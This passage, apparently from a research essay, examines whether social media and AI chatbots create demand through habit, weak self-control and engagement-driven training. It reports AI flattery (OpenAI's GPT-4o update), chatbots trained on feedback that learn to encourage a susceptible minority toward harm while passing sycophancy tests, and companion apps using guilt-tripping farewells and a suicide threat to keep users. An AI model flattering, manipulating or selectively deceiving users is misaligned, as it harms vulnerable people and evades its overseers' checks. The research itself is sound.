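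These numbers are enough to estimate b and δ in Becker and Murphy's habit model. The extra use that each unit of past use brings, b, is 19/56, or 0.34. If past use had no effect beyond three weeks, the final reduction would have been 0.34 × 19, or about 6 minutes. It was 12 minutes, which implies that about 70 percent of the stock of past use fades every three weeks, so δ is 0.70. For the average user, social media is habit-forming, but b is well below δ, so it lacks the tipping point that Becker and Murphy expected of strongly addictive goods. Some individuals may have a higher b.

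The same two numbers give a rough estimate of created demand. When use is steady, habit accounts for b/δ of it, or 0.34/0.70 = 49 percent. Allcott and his coauthors get a similar result from their full model, in which use would be 75 minutes a day lower without habit. Those minutes exist only because people used the apps before. However, these estimates extrapolate from a three-week cut in use to having no habit at all. The lasting reduction might also have another cause. For example, online friendships can lapse during a break, leaving people with less to come back to.

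Participants' behavior in the weeks before the payment is evidence against Becker and Murphy's assumption that people plan ahead. In the model, people who plan ahead would cut their use by about 16 minutes a day in those weeks to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut 5 minutes a day, and only 2 in the second half of the period, when the cut should have been largest. They cut back so little even though they understood their habit well enough to predict, correctly, that the payment would reduce their use even after it ended.

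### A limit that people set themselves

Allcott and his coauthors also tested whether people use the apps more than they want to, which habit alone doesn't show. They let a random 60 percent of participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Some people could override the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not override it at all. Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid for setting them.

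A person who always sticks to her plans has no use for a tool for limiting her own use, so demand for it is a sign of a self-control problem. In the last three weeks of the experiment, after the surveys had ended, 78 percent of participants still had limits strict enough to affect their use. Access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

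Demand for limits can understate self-control problems, since people who don't expect to give in to temptation won't ask for limits. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

The limits also shifted about 12 minutes of use a day to other apps on the same phone, roughly half of the time they had saved. The payment caused no detectable shift. Interest in limits outside the experiment seems low, since only 5 percent of recruits already used an app to restrict their phone use. The researchers had guided participants through setting limits, and they expect that merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

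### How much use comes from weak self-control

Allcott and his coauthors estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. They observed only about half of that directly. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, which is 16 percent of 153. The model then adds the effect of habit, because giving in today leads to more use later:

24.3 / (1 − 0.34/0.70) = 47 minutes

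With unrounded inputs, the result is 48 minutes, or 31 percent. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the twelve weeks, although the calculation implies that it should have grown as old habits faded. The researchers acknowledge this conflict.

The estimate could also be too low. It is based on the assumption that the limits removed all temptation, but people often overrode them. If participants had kept to their limits, they would have cut 53 minutes a day from their original use. Most of the alternative calculations in the paper give a share above 31 percent. For these participants, a sixth is a cautious estimate and a third is plausible.

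Individuals differ widely from the average. In their 2026 summary, Allcott and colleagues estimate that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The participants were also not typical Americans. The researchers recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads, which fewer than 1 percent of viewers clicked. Adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics raised the estimated effect of weak self-control, but these adjustments can't correct for an unusual interest in taking part. The experiment began early in the pandemic, when people had more free time, and before short videos had spread across most platforms.

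### Using a product and wishing it away

People can use a product more than they planned and still be glad to have it. Allcott and his coauthors put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Such estimates usually assume that everyone else stays when one person quits.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then changed what the other students would do. To encourage honest answers, they explained that a computer would draw a random offer, and that a student selected to quit would receive it only if it was above the lowest amount she had accepted. The average answers among users were:

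| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quit after other participating students have had an offer to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students quit, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Suppose a student would pay $24 to live on a campus without TikTok, but would need to be paid $55 to quit alone. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her, using TikTok alongside everyone else is worth −$24, and quitting alone is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She would be better off if TikTok did not exist, but she keeps using it because quitting alone would make her even worse off. Bursztyn and his coauthors call this a product market trap.

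Her use is created demand, and it works much like Galbraith's example of people who want what their neighbors have. It is not compulsive, because staying is the better choice as long as the others stay, and it is not latent demand, because she would rather the app had never existed. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that fear of missing out was the most common reason people kept using a platform they wished did not exist. It was the main reason for 76 percent of such Instagram users and 40 percent of such TikTok users.

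Traps also make the speed of take-up harder to interpret. With sports betting, a quick rise in deposits suggested that people had already wanted to bet. Facebook typically signed up nearly all of a college's students within days, according to a history that Braghieri and colleagues cite. Students may have long wanted something like it, but each student who joined also made staying out worse for the others, so a trap could have produced equally fast sign-ups.

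### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

Students may have paid to remove TikTok because they disliked seeing classmates on their phones, rather than because they felt left out. To test this, Bursztyn and his coauthors repeated the experiment with map apps. The average user wanted to keep them even when everyone else would lose them too. A general dislike of phones is therefore an unlikely explanation, but students could still disapprove of TikTok in particular.

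The answer of $39 is also puzzling, because users apparently valued TikTok even when many of their peers might leave, yet would pay to remove it for everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy having what others lack. Alternatively, students may have treated the question about everyone quitting as a vote on what would be good for the campus.

The money at stake in that question was also uncertain. The researchers promised to carry out the mass break only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, but the survey company's panel covered an average of 7 percent of undergraduates at these colleges. Participants in the Instagram study still put the chance of the break happening at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

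Only 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join the study. Of these, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.46 × 57 + 0.54 × 39, or about 47 percent, so selection alone doesn't explain the result. For TikTok, the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Sixty percent of users would pay for everyone to quit, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it.

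The finding is therefore more convincing as evidence that traps exist among students than as a measure of how large those traps are. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject because they founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media.

### Small gains from cutting back

People feel slightly better when they use social media less, as we would expect if they overuse it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among people who received the payment and by 0.04 among those with limits, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The improvement came mainly from better concentration. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. In an earlier experiment, four weeks off Facebook also raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 experiment, an extra five weeks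 off Facebook or Instagram raised it by only about 0.05. Participants knew the researchers had paid them to cut back, which may have influenced what they reported.

These averages include many people who had little wish to change. In the experiment with payments and limits, the benefits on a combined index of addiction and well-being were two to three times larger for people who had a stronger wish than the typical participant to restrict their use. The breaks were also short, whereas the harm from Facebook's college rollout grew over several semesters.

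Collective traps are another possible explanation, because someone who quits alone still misses out on what friends are doing. If missing out does a lot of harm, introducing Facebook to a whole college should do more harm than quitting alone does good. In the rollout study, Facebook's arrival raised a measure of severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations. In a separate study, four weeks off Facebook reduced reports of feeling depressed by 0.09. This rough comparison shows no sign that being left out does a lot of harm. But the studies covered different people and very different versions of Facebook, and people who miss out may lose friendships or information without becoming depressed.

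### Repeating the measurements with AI

Researchers could pay chatbot users to cut back for a few weeks, then record how much they use the chatbot once the payments stop. If use stays low, some of the earlier use probably came from habit. With AI companions, researchers would also need to ask about friends and family, because someone who renews a friendship while cutting back may need the chatbot less afterward, even if their habit was weak.

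Voluntary limits need more adaptation for chatbots. Most people with an AI companion use a general-purpose chatbot, so a limit on the whole app could also block their work. A limit on late-night or personal conversations would be a better test, if researchers also track whether people move to another chatbot. The limit should be easy to find and hard to override on impulse. Otherwise, low demand for it may only show that people didn't notice it or didn't expect it to help.

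Whether users would pay to have a product removed for everyone may matter less for AI companions than for other AI products. Conversations with a companion are mostly private, so few people are likely to start using one because their classmates do. But a student who avoids study assistants may still compete for grades with students who use them. If she would need money to give up her assistant alone but would pay for the whole class to lose access, her use would be created demand even if she had no trouble controlling how much she used it.

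## How AI training and design can raise use

An AI company can keep adjusting how its product talks to people until they come back more often, whereas a sportsbook does not change its odds to please the bettor looking at them. The company can do this without intending to make anyone compulsive and without knowing why a particular kind of reply brings them back.

### How feedback becomes training

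Once a chatbot has learned to predict text, companies adjust it through reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces several replies to a message, a scoring model rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more common. Companies have traditionally built the scoring model from the judgments of people paid to compare replies. Users' own reactions are free and far more numerous than these paid judgments.

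*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot using the heart emojis that people add to its replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers took a million past replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They added this prediction to the existing scores for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of the chatbot with hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the 0.1 version received hearts 9.7 percent more often than the version that ignored them, and the 0.3 version 28 percent more often.

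As the weight on hearts rose, the chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it began closing conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" Nobody at Meta had asked for that phrase, but it scored well, probably because users often leave a heart when they sign off.

Other developers train their chatbots on whether people keep talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method used on the companion app Chai. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the user saw the one with the best predicted score. Average conversations became up to 70 percent longer.

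*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement too. Most of the training reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also picked training examples partly by predicting whether the user would write back within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions it released raised use in week-long tests.

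### How a flattering version wins

In an invented example of how these methods can favor flattery, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The chatbot could reply frankly or flatter the user. The company's main score measures accuracy and usefulness, and a second score predicts whether the user will give a thumbs-up.

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
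| Predicted user feedback | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if feedback counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if feedback counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The frank reply scores higher as long as feedback counts for less than a third of the total. Above that, training makes flattery more common, even though accuracy and usefulness may still count for more than feedback.

Next comes the launch test. The company gives the old, frank version to 10,000 users and the new, flattering one to another 10,000, and counts how many return the next day:

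| | People in each group | Return to frank version | Return to flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People seeking reassurance | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 610 (61%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 3,600 (40%) | 3,690 (41%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 4,300 (43%) |

A gap of three percentage points is too large to be chance, so the company launches the flattering version. Conversations with that version supply the data for the next round of training, which may add more flattery. Unless someone splits the results, the company sees only the bottom row and doesn't learn that 210 of the 300 extra visits came from a tenth of its users. It also can't tell whether those people came back because the chatbot helped them or because they had trouble staying away.

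Some evidence supports the assumption that flattery brings people back. Platformer describes a study in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behavior, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to ask them for advice again. But stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained about its absurd praise. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". On April 28, the company began switching users back to an earlier version.

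The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This resembles the business-plan example when feedback passes a third of the total. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not measure how much of the problem came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

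The launch test also favored the flattering version. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tried several candidates on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one known internally as HH and "were more likely to come back to it daily". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI confirms in its own account that some expert testers had doubts and that it launched anyway because users had responded well.

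The claim about daily return comes from unnamed employees, includes no figure, and concerns a small test group. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the measures its tests track, but reports only that people who tried the model seemed to like it. The full release lasted only a few days, too short to show whether people would have kept coming back more often. The case is good evidence that a company can choose a version that users return to more and then regret the choice, but it doesn't show that the update created lasting demand.

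The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it returned users to a version from March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

### What changed in testing

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update without testing it for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. After rolling the update back, OpenAI promised to add such a test, to block launches over problems with a model's personality even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some updates first.

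GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o for retirement in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, MIT researchers found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. A test for flattery wouldn't necessarily catch that problem, because a chatbot can disagree with users and still be hard for them to stop using.

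OpenAI also kept return rates as a goal. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a target of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The company's new tests therefore had to catch versions that got more people to return in the wrong way.

### Training on susceptible users

A launch test can easily miss harm to a small minority. OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that 0.15 percent of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million people, but a test group of 10,000 would contain only 15 of them. If all 15 started returning daily when none had before, the overall return rate would rise by 0.15 percentage points. In a test like the invented one, chance alone would typically produce a larger difference between two identical versions.

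A launch test gives a company little reward for hooking a small group of users. But training scores each reply separately, and a chatbot can learn to treat different people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) tested this with simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up for sound advice, while a small group gave one for encouragement to do it. The chatbot learned to encourage the small group and advise everyone else properly, even when the group made up only 2 percent of users.

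The researchers had hinted in the users' descriptions that the susceptible ones were gullible or dependent, but the result held without those hints. Standard tests for sycophancy found no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples during training didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

Language models played the users in the experiment, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harmful advice. The chatbots were also small, even by the standards of 2024, and were trained to win approval rather than return visits. The study therefore shows that feedback training can lead a chatbot to single out a susceptible minority, but not how often this happens in commercial products. One reason to take the risk seriously is that gamblers who behave as if addicted respond more strongly to casino promotions than other gamblers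 do. If chatbot users are similar, a chatbot trained to increase return visits would learn disproportionately from the people who find it hardest to stay away.

### When a user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, and this gives an app one more chance to keep them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, checked how six companion apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and classified the reply. They did this 200 times for each app:

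| App | Replies with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, but one app is too few to show that the profit motive explains why it differed from the others. The audit also can't show whether the manipulation came from feedback training, a developer's instructions or the characters themselves, many of which users had created.

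De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Each received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
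| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?", with a complaint | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?", with a complaint | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

De Freitas and his coauthors summarize this as up to 14 times more engagement, counted in messages. Even the most effective reply added only 82 seconds to the conversation. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or, when a reply annoyed them, to push back. They did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who got a neutral goodbye. Three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. This fits the distinction between wanting and liking,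 since the replies kept people in the chat without making it more appealing.

The experiment is less convincing as a test of self-control, because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. Someone who stays another minute has not necessarily broken a plan. The curiosity hook also leaves the conversation unfinished, so asking "What is it?" is a normal response. The hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of chatting and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on attachment.

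These replies probably add little to total use directly. In data from two chatbots and an earlier experiment, between 12 and 23 percent of conversations included a goodbye. The five manipulative replies added an average of 44 seconds each. If 12 percent of conversations include a goodbye and 37.4 percent of those get a manipulative reply, the average gain per conversation is

0.12 × 0.374 × 44 = 2 seconds

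The gain is about 4 seconds if users say goodbye in 23 percent of conversations. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different products. The gain would be larger for heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

Manipulative farewells could matter more for whether people come back, and they may make people less likely to return. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the grabbed arm. The curiosity hook averaged 43, no worse than the neutral reply. A company might keep all five tactics if it tracked only session length, but drop the cruder ones and keep the hook if it tracked return visits.

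### Leaving a longer relationship

People in a romantic relationship with an AI companion may have more to lose by leaving than strangers in a 15-minute experiment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in such a relationship, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that followed almost every message with another question and repeatedly asked for proof of love. One woman's chatbot would block her after an argument, and winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

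Some participants had trouble leaving. A woman who had decided to delete her app said the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". A man decided to quit the companion app Kindroid but couldn't stick to it because the characters seemed so lifelike. His case comes close to compulsive demand. When another woman tried to break up with her companion, she received the message "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself". Another user had based that companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may reflect the role more than any plan to retain customers.

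Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so attempts to keep users don't always succeed. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, and the participants chose which chats to share. The interviews show how a companion can make leaving harder, but they don't measure how many users this affects.

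### Counting dark patterns

Companies can also raise use through the app around the chatbot. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin looked for dark patterns, which they define as interfaces that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare. In November 2025, they recorded themselves using Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, following the same script each time. For most of the audit, two researchers reviewed each app separately. They found 276 dark patterns, of which 87 hid or distorted information, 100 steered users' choices, and 89 fit neither category, including some that the reviewers were unsure about.

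Several of the patterns give people a reason to open the app each day. Replika, Linky and Paradot give a small reward in virtual currency for the day's first visit, and Linky displays its reward on the page that sells subscriptions. All three also have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character and unlock new features. When the researchers told Nomi they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, its reply began "Wait, please don't go!"

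Many of the 276 patterns concern money rather than time, such as unclear prices or a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Rauh and colleagues didn't apply their checklist to ordinary apps, so the total can't show that companion apps are worse than games or shopping apps. They also didn't test how users respond. In *Policy Brief on AI Companions*, a July 2026 summary for policymakers, Pandit, Rauh and colleagues concede that it is difficult to confirm how far these designs succeed in manipulating people, but argue that the presence of such designs is enough to show the designers' intent. That argument is reasonable for a daily reward, which has little purpose except to bring people back, but less convincing for a clingy reply, which a model may have picked up in training without anyone intending it.

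### When longer use is created demand

A longer session doesn't by itself show that a product has created demand. Someone who chats 82 seconds longer tonight may chat 82 seconds less tomorrow, leaving total use unchanged. The farewell experiments followed people for ten minutes at most, and Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted a week. Better evidence comes from Chai, where Irvine and colleagues split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and tracked their visits for thirty days. Retention was over 30 percent higher with the engagement-trained chatbot, so the extra use wasn't limited to a few long first sessions.

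Even so, those users had the engagement-trained chatbot for the whole month. They may have come back because it was better at something they had always wanted, which would make their extra use latent demand. In Becker and Murphy's equation, more appealing replies raise *a*, the part of use that doesn't depend on the past. To find out whether past use also mattered, Chai would have needed to move everyone to the same chatbot after a month. If users of the engaging version still chatted more than the others after the switch, exposure would have changed what they wanted.

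There is also a strong case for training on feedback, because it shows companies what people value. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and his coauthors found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later, and those who gave more thumbs-down ratings were less likely. While Meta was tuning its AI characters for engagement, it also reduced the share of replies that violated a character's instructions from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. A company that ignored its users' reactions would probably build a worse chatbot. OpenAI's spokeswoman similarly defended tracking return rates, saying they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to".

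Engagement-driven AI products often create the demand they serve. Hayek would have seen nothing wrong with a producer learning what its customers like, but visit counts don't distinguish someone who returns for help with their accounts from someone who returns after deciding to stop using the product. Training that rewards visits will favor whatever brings either of them back. To tell them apart, a company would have to ask people whether they had meant to return, or give them an easy way to limit their use and see who chooses it.

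## Experiments that assign people to companion-like AI

Lonely people are more likely to look for company in a chatbot. A survey of users will therefore find many lonely people even if chatbots cause no loneliness, just as, on the adoption account, a new casino's customers will include many problem gamblers. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

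*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested how people are affected when a chatbot acts more like someone seeking friendship. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, call this behavior relationship-seeking. It includes humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure.

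They could have told the chatbot in writing to be warm, but a user can undo such an instruction by asking it to behave differently. They used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers before the model produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

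new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector. The researchers trained it on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, so that adding it makes relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it makes distant, formal ones more likely. The model is warmest when λ is 1, coldest when λ is −1, and behaves as its developer released it when λ is 0. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered version's score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking barely changed, while the scores of chatbots with written instructions changed by about four points.

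Raising λ, the setting that controlled warmth, also made the chatbot more sycophantic. Scores on a test of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at a λ of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the main experiment used. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The main trial ran in spring 2025 with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census by age, gender and race. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five settings of λ, to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of those who started the conversations, 91 percent finished. Another 1,506 people had a single session and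 answered a survey about a month later.

The researchers measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking once a week how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They call this separation distress.

### Wanting more while liking less

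In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, they still rated the warm versions higher, but only by 4 points. The gap narrowed partly because ratings of the cold versions rose and partly because ratings of the warm ones fell slightly, by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month.

Separation distress, by contrast, was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions and grew faster. The published coefficients imply that the gap widened from about 5 points in the first week to about 7 in the fourth. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

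This pattern is not alarming by itself, since friendships also become less exciting as they deepen. Kirk and colleagues argue that the comparison with friendship fails because participants also felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks passed. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Liking, distress and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and placed the median 2025 release at 0.28. A company that tunes its chatbot for appeal would therefore have reason to make it somewhat warmer than the median, but not as warm as possible. If it relied on a short test, it would overestimate the benefit, because the gap in engagement shrank over time. At the rate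 observed, about nine of the original 11 points would have remained after a week.

The researchers also drew a trend line for each person's liking and another for their distress, then sorted people by the direction of the two lines:

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

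The people in the last row wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency formation. The 23 percent in that row includes small changes as well as large ones, because the sorting uses only the direction of each line. Distress rose for 68.2 percent of people and liking fell for 41.1 percent. If the two were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.411, or 28 percent, would have landed in the last row by chance. Fewer did, because wanting and liking usually moved together.

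The better evidence is the difference between groups that the researchers had assigned at random. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person ended up in the last row. For every 11 who got a warm chatbot and discussed personal matters, instead of a cold one and politics, there was one additional person. In percentage points, that is

1/23 = 4.3 points

1/11 = 9.1 points

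Combined with the published odds ratios, these figures imply that the share rose from about 21 percent to 25 percent in the first comparison and from about 18 percent to 27 percent in the second. So even in the group most like real companion users, about two-thirds of the people with the worrying pattern would probably have shown it if they had talked about politics with a cold chatbot.

Both estimates are imprecise. Ranges calculated from the published p-values run from about 0 to 9 points for the 4.3-point effect and from about 3 to 15 for the 9.1-point effect. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the direction they expected. With an ordinary two-sided test, the larger effect would still be clearly significant, but the smaller one would be borderline.

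### Created demand, and possibly compulsive demand

The trial provides fairly direct evidence of created demand. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm chatbot rated themselves 5.8 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future (95 percent range 3.2 to 8.5). Talking about personal matters added 7.5 points. The groups were alike at the start, so the conversations must have changed what some people wanted, or at least what they said they wanted. In the group that had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference a month later. Repetition therefore seems to matter, which is consistent with past use raising later demand.

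Participants' actions gave weaker support than their answers. The researchers told participants that they were about to shut down the servers and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44 percent did, but people who had used a warm chatbot were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those who had used a cold one. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, and the coldest also got a surprising number.

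After a month, the difference in emotional health between people who used a warm chatbot and people who used a cold one was 0.00 standard deviations (range −0.05 to 0.05). The two groups also did not differ significantly in social health, which includes loneliness. People who discussed personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had only one session. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the people who discussed personal matters missed a benefit and were not harmed.

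This experiment is the closest existing test of whether AI creates compulsive demand, because it is the only one that has assigned people at random and then tracked wanting, liking and well-being separately for a month. People in the warm groups wanted more, their enjoyment faded, and they were no better off, as one might expect early in a compulsion.

But the trial could not detect compulsive demand. The researchers set the schedule and paid £12 an hour, so participants could not overuse the chatbot or try to cut down. The trial measured "wanting" with a single question about sadness, and people can be sad when an evening class ends without being addicted to it. The trial also had no group that went without AI. It ended with the last conversation, so it can't show whether people who expected to seek AI companionship later did.

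### Comparing AI with no AI

A 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI shares some of these limits. Fang and colleagues asked about 980 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, to talk with a neutral voice, or to talk with a more engaging one. They also assigned them to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, emotional dependence or problematic use.

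The trial is better known for finding that participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, whichever version they had. Participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation has the same weakness as one from a survey. People having a bad month may have talked more because of it.

The two trials' results are compatible. Kirk and her coauthors compared groups of around 800 people. Fang and her coauthors had around 330 people for each way of talking and each kind of conversation, so they could more easily have missed a small effect. The difference between a neutral and an engaging voice may also be smaller than the difference between a warm and a cold steered model.

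*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is the best source for a comparison with ordinary life. The researchers asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other group, reported more depressed feelings, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample as 12,365 people and reports that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

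Two strengths of the trial are its size and its measure of dinners eaten alone, which depends less on mood than a question about loneliness does. The result also agrees with the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants and found that their loneliness fell. Adding AI and removing it moved loneliness in opposite directions, so a quirk of either experiment is less likely to explain the results.

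The AI itself may not have caused the harm. The researchers had asked people to bring up something personal every day, and dwelling on problems can make people feel worse whether they talk to a chatbot or write in a diary. Fréget himself told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". Participants also knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

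Here too, random assignment removes the adoption problem by taking away people's choice, but real companion users chose to use the apps. Someone who would never have opened a companion app may get less from a daily conversation than someone who has been looking for one. The French result is therefore a good estimate of what would happen if a typical adult started these conversations at someone else's suggestion, but it is less certain to apply to enthusiasts.

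The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), includes a direct measure of demand, which is how much people would need to be paid to give up personal AI conversations for a week. If a month of conversations raised that amount while making people lonelier, that would be strong evidence that the conversations had created demand without meeting a need.

### What students did once they were free to stop

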